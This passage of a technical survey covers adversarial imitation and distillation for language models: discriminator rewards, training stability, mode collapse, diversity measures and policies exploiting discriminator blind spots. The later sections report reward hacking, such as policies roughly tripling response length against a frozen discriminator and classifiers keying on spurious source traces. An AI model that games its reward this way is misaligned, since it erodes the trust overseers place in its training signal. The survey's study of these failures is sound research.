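The pool added 1 to 2 points in every row and improved results on each prompt set separately, in all 24 comparisons. These comparisons share prompts and reference answers, so they are much weaker evidence than 24 independent results would be. Still, the gain is large relative to GAD's own improvement over SFT, and for Qwen2.5-7B it was the larger of the two according to two of the three judges.

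The evidence that the gain came from steadier training is weaker. Ma and colleagues measured the discriminator's accuracy at picking out GPT-5-Chat's response just before each update. With the pool, the standard deviation of this accuracy over the run fell from 0.087 to 0.068, and the number of times it dropped below chance fell from six to one. But these figures come from a single run, and such drops were already rare without the pool, at six in 748 updates. Average accuracy was about 90% with or without the pool.

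The final discriminators from the two runs also mostly agreed, with an average correlation of 0.80 between their rankings of the same sets of eight responses. The pool changed some rewards, but nobody has shown that those changes produced the better scores.

### Keeping the scores in a group apart

A discriminator that tells GPT-5-Chat's responses from the student's with 90% accuracy can still be little help in choosing between the student's own responses, as GRPO requires. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to the pairwise loss.

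Cui and colleagues proved that, for a given teacher score and average draft score, the loss is lowest when all the student's drafts score the same. For example, if the teacher's response to a prompt scores 2 and the student's two drafts both score 0, the average loss is 0.13. If the drafts instead score 1 and $-1$, their mean is still 0 but the average loss rises to 0.18.

This only seems to contradict the density-ratio result, in which a perfect discriminator gives A and B very different scores. There, A and B each appear many times, sometimes as the demonstration and sometimes as the draft, so the discriminator has to rank them. A real response seldom appears twice, so unless the discriminator generalises from similar responses, its loss doesn't reward it for ranking one draft above another.

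Cui and colleagues measured how often eight responses to the same prompt received similar scores while Qwen2.5-3B learned from GPT-5. They called a group of eight flat if the spread of its scores was less than 15% of the spread of all scores at that step. Under GAD, about 8.5% of groups were flat, and the share barely changed over 1,500 steps. Drawing 16 responses per prompt instead of eight hardly helped in a similar test with a smaller Llama model.

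Their remedy has two parts. While the discriminator trains, a small penalty pushes the eight scores in each group towards the spacing of eight typical draws from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Then, before the policy update, the program centres and rescales the scores and raises their absolute values to the power 1.5, keeping their signs. This enlarges clear differences and shrinks doubtful ones. For example, a score of 2 becomes 2.83 and 0.5 becomes 0.35.

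With both parts, fewer than 2% of groups were flat, and in all of those the student had written the same response eight times. Qwen2.5-72B scored the students on held-out chat prompts, on which GPT-5-Chat itself scored 51.2:

| Student | SFT | GAD | GAD with calibrated scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 47.1 | 48.4 | 50.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.4 | 46.1 | 47.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 46.0 | 46.5 | 49.1 |
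| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.0 | 42.6 | 44.7 |

The spacing penalty and stretching the scores work best together. With the 3B Qwen student, the spacing penalty alone lowered the score to 47.5 after one adversarial pass over the data, though the score rose to 49.6 after a second. Stretching the scores alone gave 48.9 after one pass. The extra computation added about 0.1% to each training step.

A drawback of the penalty is that it pushes the discriminator toward the same spread of rewards whether the eight drafts differ greatly in quality or hardly at all. A policy that matched its demonstrations perfectly should get equal rewards, but the penalty would still push the discriminator to score its drafts differently. The students in these experiments were too far from GPT-5 for this to matter much.

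### Restraining the discriminator in control tasks

Researchers working with simulated robots have mostly tried to steady training by limiting what the discriminator can learn. They commonly use a gradient penalty, which increases the discriminator's loss when its output changes too steeply, or not steeply enough, as its input changes. This stops the score from jumping between 0 and 1 when the input barely changes. Spectral normalisation also limits sudden jumps, by capping how much each layer of the network can amplify a change. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, and weight decay, which keeps its weights small, are general methods for reducing overfitting.

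Orsini and colleagues compared these and three other methods. Spectral normalisation did best overall, with the gradient penalty, dropout and weight decay only slightly behind. The strong results for dropout and weight decay surprised them, because they had never seen either used in adversarial imitation learning. On the four easiest tasks, including Hopper and HalfCheetah, agents performed excellently without any of these methods, contrary to an earlier claim that the gradient penalty is necessary there. The methods helped on harder tasks, such as running with a humanoid body or using a five-fingered hand.

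Slowing the discriminator's learning can partly replace these restraints. Without any of them, the best learning rate for the discriminator was one in a million, 100 to 300 times lower than the best rate for the policy. A single hidden layer was enough for the discriminator on every task. As in RARO, old outputs helped, and the more past behaviour the discriminator could draw on for negative examples, the better. Whether and how the program rescaled the inputs to a common range often mattered more than the choice of reward formula.

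Two tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail, used demonstrations from humans instead of trained policies. On these tasks, smaller discriminators with lower learning rates did better. Orsini and colleagues conclude that a discriminator overfits more easily to human quirks, such as pausing to think before a movement. The best method on these tasks was PUGAIL, which changes the discriminator's loss to treat the policy's actions as unlabelled, since some may be as good as the expert's. This evidence comes from only two tasks, but most language-model discriminators are far larger and could memorise human quirks much more easily.

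Other methods constrain what the discriminator receives or what it outputs. The variational discriminator bottleneck, from 2018, gives the discriminator only a noisy, compressed version of its input and limits how much information gets through. In the 2018 paper, it imitated recorded movements better than GAIL did. C-GAIL, from 2024, adds a term based on control theory that pulls the discriminator's output towards $1/2$, its value when the policy matches the expert. This reduced oscillation and sped up learning on simulated robots. The comparison by Orsini and colleagues covers neither method, so it doesn't show whether they improve on a simpler method such as dropout.

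Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *FM-IRL*, restrain the policy instead. Their discriminator contains a powerful generative model of the expert's behaviour, which they warn can easily overfit and give misleading rewards in unfamiliar states. They therefore use the same model to generate expert-like states and actions, and penalise the policy for acting differently in those states, which keeps it closer to situations where the reward is reliable. Li and colleagues did something similar for dialogue by alternating adversarial updates with likelihood updates on human replies.

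Another option is to stop using adversarial training. Arulkumaran and Lillrank (2021) made this their main recommendation in *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* after tuning a range of imitation methods in a common set-up, partly because adversarial training is so unstable. RARO's experiments give a reason to doubt that the advice carries over to language models. One baseline used three rounds of DPO without a discriminator, treating the expert's answer as preferred and the policy's as rejected. On DeepMath, the 7B model trained this way reached only 36.9% in its best round, compared with 57.5% for RARO. The baseline was also unstable. GPT-5's average score for the 1.5B model's poems fell from 48.6 out of 100 after the first round to 10.3 after the second, then rose to 29.3 after the third.

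## Mode collapse and missing diversity

A stable training run can still lose much of what the demonstrations contain. The clerks quote the file number in 80% of their replies and leave it out in 20%. If a policy always quotes it, each draft looks like a clerk's reply, but the replies without a file number have disappeared. This is mode collapse on a small scale. It results from maximising a reward, and it is hard for discriminators or human judges to detect when they evaluate one output at a time.

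### The best response to a fixed discriminator

Suppose a frozen discriminator gives reply A the reward $r_A$ and reply B the reward $r_B$, and the policy sends A with probability $p$. The policy's average reward is

$$p\,r_A+(1-p)\,r_B$$

This is a straight line in $p$, so if $r_A$ is even slightly higher than $r_B$, the best policy always sends A, however much the clerks like B. With thousands of possible replies, the reward is still highest when the policy writes only the top-scoring one.

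Once the policy overuses A, refitting the discriminator lowers A's score and pulls the policy back, as in the cycling example. An entropy bonus or a KL penalty can also help. With an entropy bonus of weight $\lambda$, the best policy is proportional to $\exp(r/\lambda)$. With a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, it is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(r/\beta)$, as in RARO. The table shows the results for log-odds rewards from a perfect discriminator, frozen when the policy sent A 20% of the time. The KL penalty uses the policy from that point as its reference model.

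| Weight | Share of A with an entropy bonus | Share of A with a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 99.6% | 98.5% |
| 1 | 94% | 80% |
| 2 | 80% | 50% |
| 10 | 57% | 25% |

An entropy bonus pushes the policy towards giving every reply an equal share, so it reaches the clerks' 80% only at a weight that nobody could know in advance. A KL penalty of weight 1 gives the right shares for any set of replies, as in a perfect round of SPIN. In practice the weight is often far smaller. Ye and colleagues set it to 0.001 in GAD, which can hardly restrain the policy, so diversity depends mostly on refitting the discriminator.

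Refitting works only if the policy still writes B sometimes. If B's share has fallen to one in a thousand, fewer than 1% of groups of eight drafts contain a B. Every draft in the other groups is an A, so GRPO has no B to reinforce there, however high B's score has become.

Image GANs have a similar problem. *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2016) describes how all of a generator's pictures can move towards a single point that the discriminator currently rates as realistic. The discriminator then learns to reject that point, but its gradient pushes identical pictures in the same direction, so they never separate. *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* (2016) attributes collapse partly to updating the generator against a discriminator that has not yet adapted to the generator's changes. It instead computes the generator's update against an approximation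 of what the discriminator would become after several more training steps.

Collapse is also common when language models train on other kinds of reward. Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues (2026) show in *MaD-RL* that GRPO concentrates probability on a single kind of output. They find that entropy bonuses and higher sampling temperatures give only limited help, because both act on individual tokens and push towards a uniform distribution. Such methods can vary the wording of outputs without varying their content. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) instead adds a term to GRPO that pulls the policy's distribution towards a target derived from the rewards, so several good answers can each keep some probability.

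### Judging one output at a time

Suppose the clerks use 100 good letters equally often. One model does the same, and another always sends letter 17. A judge who knows the clerks' letters but not how often each model sends each letter will accept every letter from both models. *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation* (Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang, 2019) uses a similar example to explain why human evaluation misses lost diversity.

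A discriminator has an advantage over this judge because it was trained on the model's drafts. Letter 17 makes up 1% of the clerks' letters and all of the second model's, so a perfect discriminator gives it a score of $0.01/1.01$, or about 0.01. This score comes entirely from the frequencies the discriminator has learned, not from anything in the letter itself. A discriminator frozen before the model collapsed would not have learned these frequencies.

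These frequencies are hard to learn for a language model because there is often only one demonstration per prompt. The discriminator can still learn habits that appear across prompts, such as drafts opening with an apology more often than the clerks' letters do. But if the model always writes the same plot for one story prompt, the discriminator has only one human story to compare it with, and may not train on that prompt again until the next pass over the data. It therefore has little chance of learning how varied human stories for that prompt would be.

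### Discriminators that see several outputs

Repetition is much easier to detect in a group of outputs. Salimans and colleagues proposed minibatch discrimination, in which the discriminator still classifies each picture separately but also receives a measure of how similar that picture is to the others in its batch. If generated pictures are unusually alike, the discriminator can use this measure to identify them, and the generator can improve its score by making them more varied.

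With this method, people could tell generated handwritten digits from real ones in only 52.4% of 2,000 judgments, where guessing would give 50%. This shows that the digits looked real, but not that they were varied, because the people also judged the pictures one at a time.

*PacGAN* (Lin, Khetan and colleagues, 2017) uses a simpler method called packing. The discriminator receives several outputs at once, either all real or all generated, and gives the pack one score. Only its input layer has to grow. With packs of two, a GAN reproduced all 25 clusters of a synthetic test distribution.

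Lin and colleagues proved that packing penalises collapse in particular. Suppose the clerks write ten kinds of letter equally often. One policy drops two kinds and writes the other eight equally often. Another writes all ten, but gives five kinds a 14% share each and the other five 6% each. The table shows how often a perfect discriminator can tell each policy's drafts from the clerks' letters.

| Letters per pack | Policy that drops two kinds | Policy with uneven shares |
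|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 68% | 62% |
| 8 | 92% | 72% |

A discriminator that judges one letter at a time detects the two policies equally easily. If it judges eight letters together, it detects the policy with missing kinds of letters much more easily, so the reward pushes the generator more strongly to restore them.

Packing would need several demonstrations for a prompt to detect a lack of variety in the responses to it. The office could pack together replies to similar letters, but GAD's dataset has only one GPT-5-Chat response per prompt.

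### How few outputs can fool a discriminator

A discriminator's size also limits what it can detect. *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2017) proves that a generator with limited support, meaning a limited number of different outputs, can fool every discriminator of a given size.

Let $\rho$ be the distribution of demonstrations. Draw $m$ outputs from it at random, and let $\hat\rho$ be a generator that only ever repeats these $m$ outputs, each equally often. The discriminator has $p$ adjustable parameters, and $L$ limits how fast its score can change as they change. In its simplest form, the theorem states that if

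$$m\ \ge\ \frac{c\,p\,\log(Lp/\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

for some constant $c$, then with probability at least $1-e^{-p}$ every such discriminator satisfies

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}_{\rho}[D]-\mathbb{E}_{\hat\rho}[D]\,\big|\le\varepsilon$$

The discriminator's average score is therefore almost the same for the full range of demonstrations as for the $m$ repeated outputs. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, it can tell the two apart only about 55% of the time. Doubling the discriminator's size roughly doubles the number of outputs the generator needs.

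The proof has three steps.

1. Take one fixed discriminator. Its average score on $m$ random demonstrations is close to its average over all demonstrations, just as a large opinion poll is close to the views of the whole population. The chance of a large error shrinks exponentially as $m$ grows.
2. There are infinitely many discriminators, but those with nearly equal parameters give nearly equal scores. A finite set can therefore stand in for all of them. The logarithm of its size is roughly proportional to $p$.
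3. Choose $m$ large enough that the chance of a large error, added up over this whole set, is still tiny. The same $m$ outputs then fool every discriminator at once.

More demonstrations don't help, because the theorem holds even if the discriminator has seen unlimited examples. The limit is its capacity.

The theorem shows that such a generator exists, but not that training will find it. It also does little to explain collapse in today's language models. For a discriminator with 3 billion parameters and $\varepsilon=0.1$, $p/\varepsilon^2$ is 300 billion, and a model with close to that many different replies to one letter would hardly count as collapsed. If a chatbot keeps giving the same few answers, a more likely explanation is that its policy moved to the best response faster than the discriminator could learn the patterns in its outputs.

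*Approximability of Discriminators Implies Diversity in GANs* (Bai et al., 2018) gives a more hopeful result. It proves that GANs can in principle learn the full distribution from a reasonable number of examples, if the discriminators are good at detecting the faults of the class of generators in use. A discriminator used as a reward would therefore only need to detect faults in the generators that the policy's network could become.

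### Estimating variety from duplicates

How soon duplicates appear gives an estimate of how many different outputs a generator can produce. In a group of 23 people, two probably share a birthday, although there are 365 possible days. Similarly, if a sample of $s$ outputs has an even chance of containing a duplicate, the generator can produce roughly $s^2$ different outputs. If about half of a chatbot's batches of ten jokes contain a repeat, it can probably produce only about a hundred different jokes.

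*Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* (Arora and Zhang, 2017) applied this test to image GANs. A program picked out the 20 most similar pairs in each sample, and people checked them for duplicates. A standard GAN trained on about 200,000 celebrity photographs produced a duplicate in at least half of its batches of 400 faces, which suggests it could generate at most about 160,000 different faces. Another GAN, trained on small pictures of everyday objects, had an even chance of producing a duplicate among just 50 pictures of cars, which suggests about 2,500 different cars. The duplicates did not closely match any training picture, so the GANs were not simply memorising the data.

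The test can underestimate variety if a generator produces one picture very often but is otherwise varied, though that would also be a fault. In what they call a crude first test, Arora and Zhang also found that variety grew almost in proportion to the discriminator's size before levelling off, as the theorem would suggest. The finding may still matter for GAD, where a larger discriminator lowered the student's score. That score came from GPT-4o's ratings of individual responses, so it would not reflect whether the larger discriminator had made the responses more varied.

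One GAN in the study, ALI, did better, producing an estimated one million different faces. ALI also trains a network to turn pictures back into the random codes that generate them, and its discriminator receives each picture together with its code. However, Arora, Risteski and Zhang proved in *Do GANs learn the distribution?* that this design can't guarantee variety either.

### Imitating experts who differ

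In imitation learning, demonstrations often come from several people with different habits. In *InfoGAIL*, Li, Song and Ermon (2017) recorded people driving in a racing simulator, where they sometimes overtook another car on the left and sometimes on the right. A policy trained with GAIL passed on the right and then swung suddenly to the left once it was ahead, instead of learning both ways of overtaking.

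Li, Song and Ermon attribute this failure to the discriminator, which scores only one state and action at a time. The policy can therefore match most of the human states and actions without ever completing a left-hand pass as a person would.

InfoGAIL gives the policy a hidden code $c$, drawn at random at the start of each drive and then kept fixed. With two codes, one can come to mean "pass on the left" and the other "pass on the right". To stop the policy from ignoring the code, a third network $Q$ tries to guess it from the policy's states and actions, and the policy receives a bonus based on

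$$\mathbb{E}[\log Q(c\mid s,a)]+H(c)$$

$H(c)$ is the entropy of the code. If both codes lead to the same driving, $Q$ can do no better than assign each a probability of $\tfrac12$, and the quantity is $\log\tfrac12+\log 2=0$. If the driving always reveals the code, the quantity rises to $\log 2\approx 0.69$. Any two distinguishable styles could earn this bonus, so the discriminator's reward is needed to keep both close to human driving.

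Using 80 human drives without style labels, InfoGAIL learned to overtake on either side and to take a bend on the inside or the outside, depending on the code. $Q$ correctly identified the style of moments from the human overtaking drives 81.9% of the time, compared with 55.4% for k-means, a standard clustering method. InfoGAIL also drove slightly further before a collision than the human driver, but this comparison used no hidden code and included an extra reward for speed, so it isn't evidence that the code helps.

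The designer must choose the number of codes and their frequencies before training. If people overtake on the left 80% of the time, two equally likely codes will not reproduce that split unless the policy mixes styles within a code. *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) also notes that when a simulation takes over from a recording of a real driver, a randomly drawn code may not match that driver's style. Burn-InfoGAIL, a later version of the method, infers the code from the recorded driving first.

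Rare outcomes are also easy to miss. *Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Lacotte, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2018) shows that a policy can come close to the expert's occupancy measure and still do much worse than the expert in its worst few per cent of runs. The paper therefore compares the policy with the expert on these bad runs as well as on average.

### A student that cannot copy everything

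A small student may be unable to reproduce everything its teacher does. In a toy experiment, Ye and colleagues used a teacher whose distribution over the digits 0 to 9 had several separate peaks, and a student that could represent only one bell-shaped peak. Likelihood training, as in SFT, spread the student's probability over all the digits, while GAD concentrated it on the part of the teacher's distribution that the student could reproduce.

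The difference comes from the direction of the KL divergence. Likelihood training minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)$, so the student has to cover every peak, even if it also produces digits from the gaps between them. A log-odds reward reduces $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\rho)$, so the student does better if it concentrates on one peak and leaves out the rest.

Ye and colleagues consider this an advantage for distillation. It probably is when a user wants one good answer, since a reply halfway between two good replies may be worse than either. But a student that learns only one mode loses variety, which would be a serious fault in a model that writes stories or simulates many different users. Their main experiments don't measure how much variety GAD loses, because the judges compared individual responses.

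### Measuring the diversity that raters miss

Hashimoto and colleagues designed a measure, HUSE, that detects both poor quality and missing variety. It is twice the error rate of a classifier that tries to separate human sentences from a model's. A score of 1 means the classifier can only guess, and 0 means it is always right.

HUSE relies on the fact that a perfect discriminator needs only two numbers for each sentence, its probability under the demonstrations and its probability under the model. The model's probability can be computed directly. To approximate the probability under the demonstrations, HUSE asks 20 people to rate how typical the sentence is and averages their ratings. On Reddit comments, these averages had a correlation of 0.92 with how often a sentence occurred.

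The classifier then labels each sentence according to the 16 sentences with the most similar pairs of numbers. Running it again with only the human ratings gives a quality score. Any further drop when it also uses the model's probabilities must come from missing variety. The diversity score is 1 plus HUSE minus the quality score. Hashimoto and colleagues tested models from the late 2010s:

| Task | Temperature | HUSE | Quality | Diversity |
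|---|---|---|---|---|
| News headlines | 1.0 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| News headlines | 0.7 | 0.26 | 0.92 | 0.34 |
| Chat replies | 1.0 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Chat replies | 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| Story endings | 1.0 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.91 |

Lowering the temperature made the headlines look almost human to raters, but HUSE fell by half. For example, raters found a journalist's headline, "NFL's Bills shake up front office", no more typical than the model's plainer version, but the model would almost never have produced the journalist's. Temperature sweeps show the same trade-off between quality and diversity in text GANs.

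HUSE is harder to use today because many companies don't reveal their models' probabilities, and these are impractical to compute for a model that reasons before answering. Recent measures therefore compare a model's outputs with one another. *SetPO* (2026) represents each complete answer as a list of numbers that captures its meaning, then measures the answer's average similarity to the model's other answers to the same prompt. A high average means the answer is redundant. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trains a small classifier to decide whether two answers differ in concept. Another model labeled the training data, marking two answers as the same if each implied the other.

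In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) combined a quality reward with a learned measure of diversity in meaning. On five tests of writing and following instructions, models trained this way gave better and more novel answers than models trained on quality alone. The researchers suggest that rewarding diversity improves quality by making the model explore more during training.

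More variety can make an imitation worse, however. A policy that leaves out the file number half the time is more varied than the clerks but a worse copy of them. *Sample What You Say* (2026) makes the general point that restoring diversity is no substitute for matching a particular distribution. To match one, Kulkarni and colleagues train a model so that a chosen attribute of its outputs has specified frequencies. The office could count how often its clerks quote the file number and set that rate, 80%, as the target. But someone would first have to think of checking the file number, whereas a discriminator can find such differences without anyone specifying them in advance.

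## Outputs that exploit the discriminator's blind spots

A discriminator can find differences that nobody thought to check, but it learns them from a tiny sample of the possible texts. GAD's discriminator trained on GPT-5-Chat's responses to about 200,000 prompts and on roughly three million responses from the student. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible texts of 100 tokens. Most are gibberish that no policy would write, but even if only ten tokens made sense at each point, there would be $10^{100}$ sensible texts, and the discriminator would have to extrapolate to score nearly all of them.

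A blind spot is a region where the discriminator mistakenly gives high scores to text that doesn't resemble the demonstrations. Discriminators often extrapolate correctly to text unlike their training examples, but training moves the policy towards the texts that score highest, and some of those score highly by mistake.

A blind spot that affects very few drafts at first can spread to most of them. Suppose one draft in a thousand has a quirk that earns it 0.1 too much reward. A test on random drafts would hardly show this. But under the earlier formula for the best policy with a KL penalty, setting $\beta=0.01$ (ten times GAD's weight) makes the quirky drafts $e^{10}\approx 22{,}000$ times as common relative to the rest, raising their share from 0.1% to 96%. A real run may stop long before this, but it will keep drifting in that direction unless the discriminator's scores change.

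### A discriminator small enough to inspect

It is hard to tell what the policy is exploiting when the discriminator is a language model with billions of parameters. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, used a much simpler discriminator. Their method, PARED, reduces each response to eight numbers. Two are scores for helpfulness and harmlessness from another language model, Gemma 3 27B. Five are the response's shares of five topics, which a statistical model infers from the vocabulary. The last is the response's length in tokens, divided by 2,048.

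The discriminator is a logistic regression. It multiplies each number, each square and each product of two numbers by a learned coefficient, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability $D$. The 44 coefficients and the constant are few enough for a person to read them all. The reward is $\log D$.

The demonstrations come from GPT-5.1, despite the paper's title. It answered 2,000 prompts twice, once for adults and once for children, and each audience has its own discriminator. Wiliński and colleagues trained the policy, Qwen2.5-3B, on these 4,000 answers with supervised fine-tuning, then for 1,250 steps on the discriminator's reward. They kept the discriminator frozen in one run and refitted it on recent outputs throughout training in the other.

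They tracked the discriminator's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random demonstration above a random policy output. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the final policies against the original Qwen model, and the win rates exclude ties.

| | Frozen discriminator | Refitted discriminator |
|---|---|---|
| Average length, first 50 steps | 574 tokens | 553 tokens |
| Average length, last 50 steps | 1,480 tokens | 648 tokens |
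| AUC near the end | 0.076 | 0.54 |
| Win rate against the original model | 58.1% | 85.8% |

The demonstrations averaged 532 tokens, so the frozen discriminator led the policy to write almost three times as much as GPT-5.1. An AUC of 0.076 means that in about 92% of random pairs, the policy's output scored higher than the demonstration. Perfect imitation would give 0.5, and an AUC far below that suggests the policy is exploiting a blind spot. The policy also became worse than it was after SFT alone, when it won 79.0% of comparisons with the original model.

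The discriminator's coefficients show that the policy could raise its reward simply by writing more. In the frozen discriminator for adults, they were 2.57 for length and 2.75 for its square. Going from 574 to 1,480 tokens raises the length feature from 0.28 to 0.72. Through these two terms alone, that adds 2.36 to the log-odds and makes the odds of "demonstration" about ten times as high. For children, the odds become about eight times as high. This is not the full effect of length, because other terms multiply length by helpfulness or harmlessness and partly cancel each other.

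At the start of the run with refitting, the discriminator's AUC was 0.52, so it could barely distinguish the SFT policy's outputs from the demonstrations and had little basis for such a strong preference. A classifier this weak can still push a policy a long way in one direction.

Wiliński and colleagues then removed length from the features and repeated the comparison. The table shows win rates against the original model. They judged the versions with and without length in separate batches, so the rates are best compared within a row.

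| Features | Policy at the start | Frozen | Refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven, without length | Original model | 83.2% | 84.6% |
| Seven, without length | After SFT | 83.7% | 84.6% |
| All eight | Original model | 67.0% | 72.1% |
| All eight | After SFT | 58.1% | 85.8% |

With length removed from the features, refitting the discriminator made almost no difference. Refitting's large benefit in the last row came from correcting for length, and deleting that feature worked about as well. But deleting it required knowing which feature was bad. A discriminator that takes the whole text as input has no explicit list of features to delete from, so refitting is often the only practical option.

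The third row shows that a policy doesn't always find a shortcut. When training began from the original model, response lengths stayed close to those of the demonstrations even with a frozen discriminator.

A discriminator wasn't the best use of these features in every experiment. Wiliński and colleagues also rewarded the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores directly, with no discriminator. Starting from SFT, Qwen won only 73.8% of comparisons with this reward, less than with SFT alone. But with Gemma 3 4B as the policy, the direct reward reached 75.9% and the refitted discriminator only 61.8%.

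### The same failure in GAD

GAD's discriminator reads the whole response, and freezing it led to the same result. Ye and colleagues trained a student for one pass by SFT, trained a discriminator on that student's outputs for two passes, then froze it and used it as the reward. After about 300 steps, the student wrote responses of up to 1,300 tokens, about four times GPT-5-Chat's average. When they kept refitting the discriminator, training continued for thousands of steps without such a jump in length, and they conclude that GAD is highly reliable.

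Two details weaken that conclusion. All five refitted students still wrote longer responses than GPT-5-Chat, by 13% to 33% on average. Refitting helped prevent runaway length, but Ye and colleagues also chose each final model partly by checking that its response length was acceptable.

### Learning where an output came from

Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, retell a story from the computer scientist Tom Dietterich's laboratory. A classifier learned to identify types of bugs on microscope slides with high accuracy. It relied on the size of the air bubbles in the slides, which differed because people had prepared the slides for different bugs on different days.

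Discriminators are especially prone to this kind of mistake because any trace of an output's source helps them tell human outputs from generated ones. If the policy can reproduce the trace, as with the clerks' old telephone number, it will learn to do so. If it can't, all its outputs get low scores and it learns nothing.

*SeMAIL* (2023) trained a simulated cheetah-like robot to run, using video demonstrations with different backgrounds from the robot's own. When the discriminator received information about the whole image, it scored the robot near zero whatever the robot did, because the robot couldn't change the background. When it received information only about the robot's body, the score was close to 0.5 and the robot could learn.

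A policy that can partly control the trace may optimize for it at the expense of the task. *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) gives the example of a classifier that distinguishes cows from camels, which might rely on the scenery because cows usually stand in fields and camels in deserts. If a camera operator were rewarded for shots that this classifier labels as cows, the highest-scoring shot might show a field with no cow in it.

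### Blocks that had nothing to do with the task

In *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) studied the problem in detail with simulated robot arms. People controlled the arms to give 100 demonstrations of each task. One task was to lift a red block, and a variant added two irrelevant blocks, one blue and one green.

The table shows the best reward reached in the first 12 hours of training, out of a maximum of 200. TRAIL is the method Żołna and colleagues propose.

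| Task | GAIL | TRAIL |
|---|---|---|
| Lift the red block | about 165 | about 155 |
| The same with two extra blocks | about 30 | about 180 |

With the extra blocks, GAIL's discriminator reached perfect accuracy by memorising the blocks' starting positions in all 100 demonstrations. The arm couldn't control where the blocks started, so the discriminator gave it no useful reward.

Two tests support this explanation. GAIL did much better when Żołna and colleagues started the arm's practice episodes from the block positions in the demonstrations. They also recorded 25 new human demonstrations. The discriminator scored its training demonstrations near 1 but the new ones below 0.5, so it misclassified the new human behaviour as the robot's.

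General restraints on the discriminator did not solve the problem. Spectral normalisation helped slightly, but GAIL still failed with the extra blocks. The discriminator must locate the red block in the image to give a useful reward, and the same ability lets it memorise where the other blocks are.

The problem can also get worse as the policy improves. Early on, the discriminator can recognise the robot by its clumsy movements. Once the robot lifts the block as a person would, only irrelevant differences remain. Żołna and colleagues therefore ended practice episodes early when the discriminator's scores suggested success, so that successful behaviour stayed rare in the robot's data. The GAIL results in the table include this precaution.

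TRAIL takes the first ten frames of each demonstration and each practice episode, before the arm has done anything relevant to the task, so any difference between the two sets of frames must be irrelevant. Whenever the discriminator separates them at least as well as chance, TRAIL reverses the discriminator's training objective on those frames, which makes it unlearn whatever it was using to tell them apart. The method also worked when the gripper was a different colour in the demonstrations.

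The office could try something similar with the address lines of its letters. If the discriminator can recognise a clerk's letter from the address lines alone, it is using something irrelevant, such as the old telephone number. This wouldn't help with irrelevant habits in the body of the letter, though. TRAIL depends on someone identifying material that contains traces of the source but nothing about the task, and in text the same sentence often contains both source traces and task content.

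### Positive examples from the policy itself

In one of PARED's tests, Wiliński and colleagues trained discriminators to separate GPT-5.1's demonstrations from responses by GPT-OSS-20B, and reached an AUC of 0.875. When they instead compared the demonstrations with GPT-5.1's own responses to a neutral prompt, without the instructions about the audience, the AUC fell to 0.676. Much of the original accuracy therefore seems to have come from recognising which model wrote the response, rather than judging how well it suited adults or children.

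A discriminator like this can be a poor guide to quality. When Wiliński and colleagues used one to pick the best of 16 responses by GPT-OSS-20B, the pick beat a random alternative in only 58.2% of decided comparisons. They suggest the gain was small partly because the 16 responses were often very similar.

*Inverse-RLignment* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2024) proposes replacing the demonstrations, as the discriminator's positive examples, with outputs from a model trained on them by SFT. The negative examples are the original model's outputs. Both sets come from nearly the same model, so fewer of the differences between them reflect only their source. Sun and van der Schaar expected the worst results from comparing the demonstrations with the SFT model's outputs. SFT has already removed many of the useful differences between these two, so the discriminator is more likely to rely on traces of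 the source.

They tested the idea with demonstrations from GPT-4, using GPT-2 for harmlessness and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model for helpfulness. Each discriminator picked the best of several responses from the SFT model, and publicly available reward models scored the choices. The proposed discriminator did better than both versions trained on demonstrations. In a separate test, GPT-4 rated its choices above the SFT model's ordinary responses in 68% of comparisons for harmlessness and 93% for helpfulness.

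This is good evidence for using the reward to choose among responses, but Sun and van der Schaar never trained a policy on it, so we don't know how reliable it would remain during training. The models also learned from GPT-4, and GPT-4 judged how well they had learned.

The method is also limited because SFT teaches a model the demonstrator's irrelevant habits along with the useful ones. If the SFT model prints the old telephone number, the discriminator will still reward it. Changing the positive examples removes only the traces that SFT fails to copy, along with any useful qualities it fails to copy.

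### What refitting can't correct

Refitting the discriminator stopped responses from getting longer in both PARED and GAD because long responses soon filled its training data and it could detect length. An exploit can survive refitting if it is rare in the training data or if the discriminator can't detect it.

Wiliński and colleagues proved that PARED's discriminator can do no better than guessing whenever the demonstrations and the policy's outputs have the same average for every feature, every feature's square and every product of two features, however else they differ. Suppose three quarters of the clerks' letters have 200 words, an eighth have 100 and an eighth have 300. A policy writes half its letters with 150 words and half with 250. Both sets average 200 words, and the averages of the squared lengths are also equal. If the discriminator's inputs are length and its square, the best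 it can do is give every letter a score of 1/2, even though none of the policy's letters is the same length as any of the clerks'.

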